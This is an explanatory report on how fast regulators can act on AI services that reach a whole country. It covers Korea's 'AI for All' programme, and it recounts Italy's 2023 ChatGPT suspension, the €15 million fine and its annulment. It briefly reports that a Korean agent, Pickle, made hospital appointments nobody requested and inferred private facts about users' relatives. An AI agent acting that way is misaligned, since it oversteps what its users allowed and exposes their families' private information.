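# Can AI regulators act fast enough to respond to national-scale deployments?

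## What is a national-scale deployment, and what counts as a regulator's response?

A national-scale deployment is an AI service offered to, or used by, a large share of a country's people, whether a company launches it or a government distributes it. Most are chatbots, which answer questions and write text in ordinary language. A growing number are also agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a ticket or filing an application. Public bodies in many countries have legal powers over these services under laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, product safety and, lately, AI itself. They investigate, hear from the company and publish a reasoned decision, which usually takes months and often years, while a popular service can gain tens of millions of users in weeks.

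Regulators can act ex ante, before a service launches, or ex post, once people are using it. Much of the disagreement over whether they act fast enough arises because people have different types of action in mind and compare different dates.

### South Korea's "AI for All"

On 13 July 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened bidding for a chatbot and a public-service agent that will be free to all 52 million residents, Stan (2026) reported in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*. The programme runs through 2030. It will have no usage limits, and at least half of the AI models behind it must be Korean. The ministry wants to narrow the gap between people who use AI and people who do not. It also wants to reduce reliance on foreign services, whose owners can raise prices or withdraw products at will, according to Koh (2026) in *Public service 'AI for Everyone'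 set for launch within this year*.

At a briefing on 21 July, a ministry official, Lee Jong-geun, was asked whether a September beta and a December launch left enough time. He agreed that the schedule was tight, and added that the companies would be building a service on finished models, which takes less time than developing new ones (Ahn (2026), *'AI for All': beta in September, service in December*). Bids closed on 11 August. On 28 August the ministry picked three consortia, led by the phone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, owner of the messaging app KakaoTalk. The government is lending them 512 Nvidia B200 processors this year, 256 to the top-ranked bidder and 128 to each of the others, and will pay towards running costs from 2027 (Ahn and Jung (2026), *The real 'AI for All' contest begins*). The beta then slipped by a month, to October.

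On 2 December the ministry confirmed the 15 December launch date and said that each company was in a final review of its own service, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). A launch on that date would make the services available nationwide 155 days after the call for bids and 109 days after the companies were chosen.

Accounts differ slightly on what South Korea's public AI service will offer when it launches on 15 December. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the Cabinet on 1 December that it would help with taxes and official certificates and detect users' locations to offer relevant services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). He also mentioned agent functions connected to government systems. But the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA),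 which runs the project for the ministry, describes the December version as a general chatbot. Agents that book train tickets or alert people to benefits they can claim are due to follow in 2027, according to Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Phone, portal, KakaoTalk: three firms compete with 'AI assistants'*.

There is little public record of checks before launch. Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), offers a voluntary pre-launch review, which began as a pilot on 13 October 2023, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC to commence AI oversight* (2023). As of early December 2026, nothing published shows that "AI for All" went through this review or that the commission examined the service in some other way, though a confidential review is possible. The commission's public work has been more general. On 30 July it issued privacy guidelines for AI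 in the public sector, which it described as support for government agencies adopting the technology (PIPC, 2026). On 28 September its chair, Song Kyung-hee, met the heads of Korea's three mobile operators, all of which belong to one of the consortia. Afterwards an official said there was broad agreement on inspecting the operators' data protection and publishing the results, according to Ahn's *CEOs take charge of privacy themselves* (2026). That inspection would cover the companies' handling of customer data in general and has no announced link to the new service.

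The selection of bidders served only in part as a safety review. *Five firms pass 'AI for All' document screening* (Seo, Ahn and Choi, 2026) reports that bidders in the presentation round could earn 50 points for convenience and for plans to win and keep users, 30 for quality and stability, and 20 for their contribution to the Korean AI industry. Ahn and Jung's account of the same round has "safety" in place of "stability"; the two Korean words differ by one letter. Even if "safety" is correct, it shared the 30 points with quality, and privacy had no category of its own.

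Basic questions about data access and liability were still open in the last weeks before launch. In mid-November the government had no single standard for how much access a privately built assistant could have to public records, according to an industry source in Lee Gu-soon (2026), *Free 'AI for All' for the whole nation launches next month*. Officials planned to decide this using the results of a closed beta that ran through October and November. On 23 October the opposition legislator Kim Jang-gyeom asked who would pay if the assistant misinformed an elderly person about how to claim the basic pension, since several companies and models were behind each answer. The ministry replied in writing that it would discuss with the companies writing into the terms of use their duty to receive, investigate and settle such claims, and would consider giving users access to their own logs as evidence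 (Seo (2026), *Government moves to write liability for 'AI for All' into terms of use*).

On 26 November, nineteen days before launch, NIPA's president Park Yun-kyu said that problems with agents had not weighed very heavily when his agency first planned the project. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'AI for All' also prepares for agents' side effects* that his remark followed problems with Pickle, a commercial Korean agent that had recently become popular. Pickle had telephoned hospitals to make appointments nobody had asked for, and had inferred private facts about users' relatives from linked data. By the time Park spoke, NIPA and the three companies were sharing plans for guardrails, and the ministry was considering an amendment to the AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI law, to define agents and set rules for them.

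That law is already in force, and it lists public services among ten "high-impact" fields that carry risk-management duties. Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, counts this as a lead over Europe and the United States, but concludes that the capacity to evaluate how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services "remains to be built". That conclusion seems fair, given the evidence from the autumn.

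### Other ways to reach a whole country

Malta instead bought access to a foreign product. On 16 May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced with the Maltese government that every citizen could have ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, free for a year after completing an AI course written by the University of Malta. The first phase began that month, and the offer extends to residents and to Maltese citizens abroad. The course slows uptake because people get access only when they finish it. In a staged rollout in the safety sense, the provider starts with a small share of users and widens the release only if no serious problem appears. Malta's rollout does not meet that definition, because nothing in the announcement makes the next phase depend on what happened in the last one.

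In the United States, the government is equipping its own workers with AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, says it agreed terms with OpenAI in September 2026 that run for 27 months from 1 October. The deal waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported OpenAI's claim that over a million government employees already had ChatGPT under earlier deals and that the new one opens it to about 23 million people. California followed on 4 December with a statewide agreement for state and local staff, who serve nearly 40 million residents (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* (2026)).

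Twenty-three million is about one in fifteen Americans, so the federal deal on its own is a borderline case of national-scale deployment. It also matters because a benefits office that drafts its letters with ChatGPT affects people who have never opened the program and may not know the office uses it.

Most national-scale deployments involve no government. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 800 million weekly users. In the EU, ChatGPT's search function averaged about 41 million monthly users over the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million over the six months to September 2025, according to OpenAI's filings under the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines to publish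 user counts.

Companies seldom publish such counts by country, so a national regulator may learn that a service has become national only from newspapers or complaints. A growing share of launches also skips the growth phase, because a company that already has the users can reach nearly everyone on the first day, with or without a government programme. *SKT by phone, KT through everyday services, Kakao through KakaoTalk* (Seo, 2026) notes that Kakao plans to offer its version of "AI for All" through KakaoTalk, which has some 48 million users in a country of 52 million. KT will put its assistant inside a web portal, a property site, a fashion shop and its television service.

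### When the state distributes what it supervises

A government that provides an AI service to the public is also responsible for regulating it. Korea is the clearest example of the difficulty this creates. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose the operators, supplies their processors, announced the launch date and will help pay for the service. It is also in charge of the AI Basic Act, and its minister is a deputy prime minister. If the assistant gives people wrong pension advice in January, the officials who would have to order a correction under that act work for the minister who promised the product.

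Lee Jong-geun told the July briefing that user numbers would ultimately decide how well a service had done, and that the ministry might replace an operator with markedly few users. This is a sensible way to avoid funding an unpopular service, but it also rewards operators for adding features quickly, and a cautious operator could lose its place. President Lee Jae-myung has floated a "data dividend", some economic benefit for users who share records of how they use AI. Song, the privacy commissioner, had argued in September that one-off consent is not enough for agents, and that organisations must keep managing what an agent may do and be able to prove that they are doing so. The two ideas are not entirely incompatible, but the commission will have to reconcile them while dealing with a programme identified with the president.

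A state that buys or sponsors a service does have powers that no regulator has. It can write safeguards into the contract, withhold processors or next year's funding, and decide which public records the assistant may access. It can do all this before launch and without an investigation. It also knows the launch date months ahead, which the authorities that first faced ChatGPT did not. Korea's privacy commission had 155 days' notice, and the ministry had bargaining power throughout. But the bargaining came late. The companies won their places in August, and talks on guardrails were still going on in late November. The ministry had settled the question of user data early, by leaving storage and liability with the companies and promising to watch closely.

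Malta has a conflict of interest similar to Korea's, but narrower. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which manages the distribution of ChatGPT Plus, began in 2018 as a certifier of new technology such as blockchain systems, and Malta has since made it one of the national authorities that enforce the EU AI Act. It therefore promotes a product in a sector it polices, but it has little power over that product. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Complaints about personal data go to Malta's data protection commissioner and then to Ireland's authority, which leads on OpenAI's cross-border cases under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because the company has its EU base in Dublin. The Maltese state can give ChatGPT to its citizens in a few weeks but has to rely mostly on the Commission and the Irish authority to correct it.

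Where the offices that buy and enforce are truly separate, a state can buy from a company while suing it. If *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026) is correct, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI while the state's technology department signs up for its software. The contract did not end the lawsuit, which is roughly what independence requires.

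### Who can act

Five kinds of body come up repeatedly, and a chatbot may be subject to several of them or, for a particular harm, to none.

**Privacy regulators** have been the quickest to act on chatbots, because nearly every chatbot processes personal data and is therefore covered by existing law from the day it launches. In the EU, these are the data protection authorities, including Italy's Garante, that enforce the GDPR, in force since 2018. They can order a company to stop processing data and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Korea's PIPC began full-scale inspections this year, before any incident has occurred, and since September it can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue, as Song told legislators in October (Ahn and Choi (2026), in *Privacy chief feels 'heavy responsibility' over credit data leaks*). Privacy law is poorly suited to some harms, though. For example, a chatbot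 that gives a stranger dangerous medical advice may have handled that person's data properly.

**Consumer regulators**, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, police misleading claims and unfair treatment of customers. The laws they enforce are broad enough to cover a false promise about what a chatbot can do or a design that exploits children. In many countries they need a court ruling or a signed settlement before a company has to change anything.

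**Online-safety regulators** deal with illegal content and the protection of children on internet services. Britain's Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner are the best known. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to have a service blocked. Legislators wrote most online-safety laws with social media and search engines in mind, and a chatbot that only talks privately with one user can fall outside them.

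**Product regulators** are used to blocking products before they are sold. Medicines agencies review many medical devices, including those that use AI, before they go on sale, and safety authorities can order dangerous toys off the shelves. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not this type of product, even when millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The EU's AI Act extends product regulation to "high-risk" AI systems, with national authorities monitoring the market.

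The **AI Office**, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Developers train these models, and many services then build on them. The office can demand documents, test a model and propose fines. Because a single change to a model could alter hundreds of services at once, this is potentially a fast way to respond, though the office shares oversight with all the national bodies above.

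### A clock with six marks

Once a system has been deployed, regulators have two main kinds of binding act. An urgent order is temporary, and the regulator can issue it within days, before finishing its investigation, on the ground that waiting would do harm. A final decision closes the investigation with findings and perhaps a fine. It takes much longer because the company can appeal to a court, and to survive an appeal the decision needs evidence, the company's defence and a written answer to that defence.

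Noting the dates of six events in each case makes the cases easier to compare. The last column of the table gives the days for an invented case.

| Mark | What counts | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The public can use the service | 0 |
| First public sign of a problem | A dated report, complaint, leak notice or regulator's statement | 90 |
| First binding step | The first order on how the service may run | 100 |
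| Change to the service | The company withdraws, limits or alters it | 102 |
| Final decision | The ruling that closes the investigation | 700 |
| End of court review | The last judgment, or the end of the time for appeal | 1,300 |

Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT is called both swift and slow because people measure the response differently. The regulator issued its order ten days after the first public sign of a problem, but people had used the unaltered service for 102 days. A decision on whether the company had broken the law took 700 days, and a final ruling took 1,300. All four figures are correct, and a critic and a defender of the regulator can each choose one in good faith.

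For people exposed to a harm, the most important figure is response time, which ends when the regulator's action changes the service. It can start at launch or at the first public sign of a problem, and the choice affects who is blamed for a delay. Counting from the first public sign measures how alert the regulator was. Counting from launch also includes the time before anyone noticed a problem, which may reflect the company's secrecy or a subtle fault. The time between the regulator's order and the change depends on how willing the company is to comply and how hard the fix is.

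Launch is the better starting point for measuring harm, and total use before a correction can grow faster than the delay. Suppose a service gains users at a steady rate of g per day. After t days it has gt users, and total use so far is gt²/2 user-days. A correction on day 60 instead of day 30 therefore comes after four times as much use. If the service launches to an existing base of N users, as KakaoTalk would allow, total use is Nt. Doubling the delay then only doubles total use, but daily use is at its full level from the first day.

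Real cases do not always fit these marks. A company may change its service before any order arrives because a regulator or newspaper called, so the fourth mark comes before the third. A request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, obliges the company to reply but lets the service run unchanged in the meantime, so it does not count as a first binding step. Some cases never reach the last two marks.

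A launch can be hard to date. "AI for All" had a closed beta in October 2026, opens to everyone on 15 December and is due to gain agents that act for the user in 2027. It is sensible to date the chatbot's launch to 15 December. An agent that can make a booking or file an application is different enough that regulators' response time should be measured separately, starting when the public gets it. The first public signs of trouble for those agents have already come, from Pickle, and the ministry and the privacy commission still have some months to act before the agents are released.

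## What happened when Italy stopped ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The interface was only in English, and OpenAI had no office in the European Union. By March 2023 ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, about 3% of the population. Then a data leak drew the attention of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and within two weeks OpenAI had closed the service to Italians. OpenAI restored access four weeks later with some changes. The investigation continued until November 2024 and ended in a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026.

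The leak lasted nine hours on 20 March 2023. A fault in the code that queues users' questions and ChatGPT's answers sent some of them to the wrong people. Users saw the titles of strangers' conversations and could see some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, the fault affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours, and up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI repaired it the same day.

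The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the responsible data protection authority. OpenAI reported its leak in time, but to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because it was about to set up a subsidiary in Dublin and assumed the Irish regulator would tell the other European authorities. Italy's regulator, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press.

### Ten days from leak to order

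On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed urgent order no. 112 on his own. The authority's internal rules allow this when the four-member board cannot meet in time, and the board ratified the order on 8 April. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. It temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It did not require anyone to block the website, but a chatbot cannot serve account holders without processing their data, so OpenAI had to shut out its Italian users.

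He did not first have to prove that the company had broken the law or get anyone's agreement abroad. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company's cross-border cases go to a lead authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority could act on its own territory under Article 55.

The leak prompted the order but was not one of its grounds. The Garante had four concerns:

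- OpenAI did not properly inform users, or the other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with that data.
- It had no evident legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13.

All of this had been true since launch, and a regulator could have noticed it in December 2022 by using the service and reading its privacy policy. The ten days from leak to order therefore show how quickly the Garante acted once newspapers had alerted it. By the time of the order, people in Italy had been using the service for 120 days with the problems the Garante objected to.

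### Nine conditions for coming back

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April offering to meet. The Garante's board and OpenAI's top managers talked by video on 5 April, and on 6 and 7 April OpenAI sent letters promising to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the order. The board answered on 11 April with order no. 114, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine measures under Article 58(2)(d), the power to make a company bring its processing into compliance in a specified way by a specified date. OpenAI had to carry out the first seven by 30 April. Once it had, the Garante would suspend the urgent order because, as its press release *ChatGPT* (2023) explained, the matter would no longer be urgent.

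ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, the day OpenAI reported that it had done what the first seven points required. Some later accounts, including the timeline in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), wrongly give the date as 11 April.

| No. | What the Garante required | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data and what rights people have, whether or not they use ChatGPT | 30 April | Published one |
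| 2 | Let anyone, user or not, object to training on data about them that came from third parties | 30 April | Put up an online form |
| 3 | Let anyone have false data about them corrected or, where that is technically impossible, deleted | 30 April | Took requests by form and email; still researching correction |
| 4 | Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Did so |
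| 5 | Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6 | Give users an easy way to keep their chats out of training | 30 April | Put up a form |
| 7 | Turn away users who declare an age under 18 | 30 April | Turned away under-13s; let in those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent agreed |
| 8 | Submit a plan for real age checks, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Sent a list of options on time; named a supplier on 29 September |
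| 9 | Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Used two newspapers and its own website, without agreement |

Within 17 days of the order, OpenAI dealt with the seven measures blocking its return to Italy. After the service resumed, OpenAI announced its age checks one day before the deadline and failed to deliver the campaign. The Garante had reserved the right to issue another urgent order if OpenAI fell short, but did not issue one. Most of the first seven measures also took little work, because a company can write a notice, move a link or add a form without changing its model.

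The exception was measure 3. A language model doesn't keep a record on each person that someone could correct. It builds each answer by predicting one likely word after another, and a false claim about someone has no single source inside it. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it first tried to train the error out and, if that failed, kept the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers. It also said that no such model could be fully accurate and that it had warned users of this since launch. In its final decision, the Garante called the problem far from solved, treated the infringement as ongoing, and sent that part of the case to Ireland.

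OpenAI built a looser age gate than the Garante had described, but the service still came back. The Garante later counted the gate in the company's favour when it set the fine. Asking for a date of birth stops only children who answer honestly, which is why measure 8 required proper checks. At the end of May OpenAI listed five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, and noted that European authorities had no common position on the subject. The Garante replied on 22 June that it was the company's job to choose.

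OpenAI chose Yoti, an age-checking firm, and after a short trial settled on three methods: a selfie that software uses to estimate age, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti gave OpenAI only the result. The selfie method was off by 1.79 years on average, so some children of 11 or 12 would pass as 13. The system applied only to users in Italy.

Measure 9, which required a public information campaign, caused the worst dispute. On 15 May OpenAI ran advertisements in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and *La Repubblica*'s business supplement carried an interview with Mira Murati, its chief technology officer. OpenAI also had a web page and a video it hoped to publish jointly with the Garante. It had not used radio or television, and it had not agreed the content with the Garante beforehand. On 18 May the Garante expressed its "strong opposition" and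 asked for a new plan by the next day, then extended the deadline to 23 May. OpenAI offered broadcast messages, but the Garante found them below expectations and declined to lend its logo.

OpenAI said afterwards that it had misunderstood the order, and that in early 2023 it had fewer than 400 employees and no marketing department, while authorities all over Europe were writing to it. This explanation is believable, but the campaign was the only measure aimed at millions of Italians who had never opened ChatGPT and whose data OpenAI had probably used. They were the people least likely to see a notice on OpenAI's website.

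### The slow track

Meanwhile, the Garante was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law before 30 March 2023. It sent a request for information on 4 April, which OpenAI answered on 19 May, and a second on 6 October, which OpenAI answered on 20 November. On 26 January 2024 the Garante opened formal proceedings by notifying the company of its charges. OpenAI filed a written defence on 11 March, attended a hearing on 11 April and sent a last letter on 23 April. The board adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced the fine on 20 December (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*).

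The final decision came 583 days after the urgent order. OpenAI took 45 days over each of its three main replies, or 135 days in all, which is less than a quarter of the total. The Garante took 400 days, more than two thirds of the total: 140 between the first answer and its second request, 67 between the second answer and the charges, and 193 between the last letter and the decision. In the summer of 2023 it was also arguing about the campaign and the age checks, and during the final 193 days a taskforce of European data protection authorities published a joint report on ChatGPT.

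The Garante found five infringements. OpenAI had not reported the leak to the right authority, and it could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before launch. Its privacy policy, available only in English, did not explain training. OpenAI also had no way of checking users' ages and had not run the campaign as ordered.

OpenAI's own documents weakened its case on the legal basis. They showed that the company and its lawyers began the assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI replied that the GDPR did not yet apply on launch day, because ChatGPT was a research preview and became subject to European law only once people in the EU discovered it and began using it as a service. The Garante answered that the test is whether the company intended to offer a service, and that a free, easy-to-use website open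 to the whole world clearly showed that it did.

The Garante fined OpenAI €9 million for the infringements over legal basis, transparency and age checks. The fine for the unreported leak was only €320,000, because the leak was small and the company had reacted well. The botched campaign drew a fine of €5.68 million, nearly 18 times as much. The total was 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023, well under the 4% limit. The Garante also ordered a new information campaign, this time for six months. OpenAI could have closed the matter by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

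### Why the court annulled the decision

Filing the appeal automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine too, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. The court moved the final hearing from December 2025 to 18 March 2026 and ruled that day.

In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not go into the other nine. The first was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. While the case was open, OpenAI had acquired a European base: it had founded OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment. Colla reasoned as follows:

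1. ChatGPT's processing affects people in several EU countries, which makes it cross-border. Article 56 of the GDPR gives such cases to the lead authority where there is one.
2. The GDPR does not state what happens to an open case when a company acquires its first EU establishment halfway through.
3. The European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, dealt with this in its Opinion 8/2019. An open case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already taken a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but Colla treated it as authoritative guidance.
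4. The Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024. When Ireland became the lead on 15 February, it had not yet decided them.
5. It should therefore have handed the case over at once. The decision of November 2024 came from an authority that no longer had the power to take it.

The Garante had anticipated the objection. It argued that the board's opinion covers only infringements still going on when the lead authority changes, and that the authority competent at the time keeps its power over those already complete. In its view, OpenAI had committed five infringements that were complete before Ireland's regulator became the lead authority. OpenAI had failed to report the leak on 23 March 2023, had launched without a legal basis, proper information or age checks on 30 November 2022, and had missed the campaign deadline on 15 May 2023. The Garante considered the accuracy problem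 to be continuing, so it referred it to the Irish regulator.

Colla rejected this for several reasons. The board had written that the questions "mainly" concern continuing infringements, and "mainly" does not mean "only". She took the board to mean that a long infringement is more likely to overlap with a change of lead authority. She also thought the distinction unworkable, because a court would have to examine what a company did, and for how long, before it could tell whether the authority had been entitled to examine it. A single case could end up split between two countries, as this one had. When the Garante argued that the rules in force at the time of the infringement should govern, she replied that only the facts had changed. She noted that other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

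Her criticism of the distinction finds some support in the Garante's own decision. To establish its competence, the Garante treated the lack of information and age checks as infringements completed on launch day. To assess how serious they were, it described them as lasting from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023. The Garante could reasonably reply that the label didn't affect its competence, because both dates fall well before February 2024. But that holds only if infringements that have ended stay with the old authority, which the court denied.

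The GDPR leaves a national authority some power even where a lead authority exists. It can handle matters that affect people only in its own country, take provisional measures in an emergency, and act when the lead authority declines a case. Colla found that none of these applied.

No court has ruled on the alleged violations, because once a judge finds that the wrong authority took a decision, whether the decision was right no longer affects the outcome. OpenAI had asked the court to strike out only the fine and the campaign, or at least to reduce the fine. Colla annulled the whole decision, including its findings, and made each side pay its own costs because the questions were new.

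The Garante came closer to avoiding this than the length of the case suggests. A final decision before 15 February 2024 would have fixed its competence permanently. The hearing took place 76 days after the Garante issued the charges. On the same timetable, it would have had to issue them by 30 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's second answer, and the board would have had to decide on the day of the hearing. That would have been very tight, but it would have been manageable if the Garante had sent its second request in June instead of October. OpenAI had given some warning, since its new privacy notice, dated 15 December 2023, was to take effect on 15 February.

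### Who has the case now

Lawyers disagree about whether any authority can still act on the alleged violations. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) that the file moves to Dublin, where the Irish authority will presumably deal with them. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, are more worried and find the court's reasoning on competence unpersuasive. They argue, as PPC Land reports it, that Colla held that Italy had lost competence over the case but did not hold that Ireland had acquired it. OpenAI should have reported the leak to the Garante by 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI Ireland came into existence. If the Irish authority has no power over conduct that old, no authority in Europe does. They would like the EU's Court of Justice to settle the point.

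The board's opinion favours the law firm's reading. In the passage Colla relied on, the new lead authority continues the proceedings, which makes little sense if it cannot examine earlier conduct. But Ireland was not a party to the case and the judgment does not bind it. There is also a practical obstacle, because the Garante sent Ireland only the accuracy problem and other continuing matters, including whether legitimate interest was a lawful basis for training. It kept the five completed infringements, and someone would have to send those too.

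By early December 2026 the Irish authority had published no decision on any of this, and there was no public sign that the Garante had appealed. When the ruling came out, the Garante said it could not assess an appeal until it had seen the reasoning, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The full text became public on 28 May, and in June Christakis and Monga still described an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, as possible. *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), a page in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, listed nothing after the annulment as of 21 November. The normal deadline for an appeal is six months from publication, plus the August court recess. Colla signed the reasoning on 23 March, so the deadline would have passed in late October.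 An appeal may have been filed without either side announcing it.

### A quick success or a lost case

Here are the intervals between the main dates:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 30 November 2022 | Urgent order, 30 March 2023 | 120 |
| Leak, 20 March 2023 | Urgent order, 30 March 2023 | 10 |
| Urgent order, 30 March 2023 | Service restored, 28 April 2023 | 29 |
| Urgent order, 30 March 2023 | Final decision, 2 November 2024 | 583 |
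| Urgent order, 30 March 2023 | Annulment, 18 March 2026 | 1,084 |

People who think the Garante did well point out that within 29 days it got OpenAI to publish a notice on training, let people who had never used ChatGPT opt out, and ask users their age. At the hearing, OpenAI confirmed that non-users had no way to opt out until the Garante stepped in. The company had already put an opt-out form for users online in February 2023 and revised its privacy policy on 14 March, so in those areas the order mostly sped up changes that were under way.

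The Garante issued its urgent order 583 days before its final decision. Had it left ChatGPT alone until then, Italians would have used the unaltered service for 703 days instead of 120. If use had grown by the same amount each day, they would have used that version about 34 times as much in total, because total use would rise with the square of the time. Opinions differ on whether the changes were worth four weeks without ChatGPT, and economists have tried to measure the losses the ban caused.

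The other reading is based on the outcome after 1,084 days. OpenAI had paid no fine, Italians had never received the information campaign first due in May 2023, and the only final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period was void. The Cross-Border Data Forum article gives the Garante full credit for the changes of 2023, but concludes that they are no substitute for a precedent that makes the rules clear to other companies. The missing precedent matters most for OpenAI's research-preview argument. No court has ruled on whether a company that releases a chatbot worldwide as an experiment has any obligations to Europeans on the first day, so the next company to do so can make the same argument.

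The Garante could stop ChatGPT in March 2023 without asking anyone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. Eleven months later OpenAI had one, which is why the Garante lost the case. Christakis and Monga warn that other companies could copy this sequence by launching from abroad, putting up with any urgent orders, and opening a real office in a country of their choice before anyone reaches a final decision. Although the sequence worked for OpenAI, the company does not seem to have planned it, since it founded its Irish subsidiary six days before the urgent order and says it had been working on the subsidiary before the leak.

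The Garante can't act against a company with a recognised EU base the way it acted against OpenAI in 2023. To stop ChatGPT in Italy today, it would normally have to use Article 66 of the GDPR, an emergency exception that limits a national order to three months while the lead authority remains in charge of the case.

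## How quickly have other regulators stopped or changed an AI service already in use?

Since Italy suspended ChatGPT, regulators have dealt with other kinds of companies and used other tools, including a court application, a daily fine, a network block, a driving permit and, in Korea, a request. In all seven cases with usable dates, including ChatGPT, the company changed its service within about three weeks of the first public sign of a problem. Few of these cases have led to a final decision.

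| Case | Launch | First public sign | First binding step | Change to the service | Days, launch to change | Days, first sign to change | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 Nov 2022 | 20 Mar 2023 | 30 Mar 2023 | 31 Mar 2023 | 121 | 11 | 2 Nov 2024, annulled 18 Mar 2026 |
| Cruise taxis, California | June 2022 | 2 Oct 2023 | 24 Oct 2023 | 24 Oct 2023 | about 500 | 22 | None; service closed |
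| Meta's AI training, Brazil | 26 June 2024 | 26 June 2024 | 2 July 2024 | mid-July 2024 | about 21 | about 21 | None; order lifted 30 Aug 2024 |
| X's training of Grok, Ireland | 7 May 2024 | 26 July 2024 | 8 Aug 2024 | 8 Aug 2024 | 93 | 13 | None; settled 4 Sept 2024 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 20 Jan 2025 | 28 Jan 2025 | 30 Jan 2025 | 29 Jan 2025 | 9 | 1 | None published; order in force |
| DeepSeek, Korea | 20 Jan 2025 | 28 Jan 2025 | None | 15 Feb 2025 | 26 | 18 | 24 Apr 2025 |
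| Grok's sexualised images | 25 Dec 2025 | by 5 Jan 2026 | 10 Jan 2026, Indonesia | 15 Jan 2026 | 21 | 10 or more | None in the UK or EU |

Some of the launch dates involve a choice. The Meta and X cases were about training on people's posts, so "launch" means the day the company began using the posts or changed its policy to allow it. For DeepSeek, the launch date is the release of R1, the model that made the chatbot popular. For Grok's images, it is the first day of a sample that researchers studied. The sixth mark, the end of court review, has no column because ChatGPT's case is the only one here in which a final decision went to court.

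A regulator acted in all seven cases. Cases where no regulator acted have no dates to record, so the usual delay is probably longer than in these seven.

### One chatbot, two regulators

The Chinese company DeepSeek's free chatbot gained millions of users within days in January 2025. In a request for information on 28 January, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data on servers in China (the Garante's *IA* (2025), a press release). A day later, the two firms behind the service replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores.

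The Garante's board checked and found that the app was gone but the website was still open to anyone who had already registered. On 30 January it ordered the firms to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it used the same power as against ChatGPT, Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. In 2023 it had only suspected OpenAI of breaking the law, but this time it declared the processing unlawful under seven articles and called the limitation "definitive". It also opened an investigation and reserved the right to take further measures.

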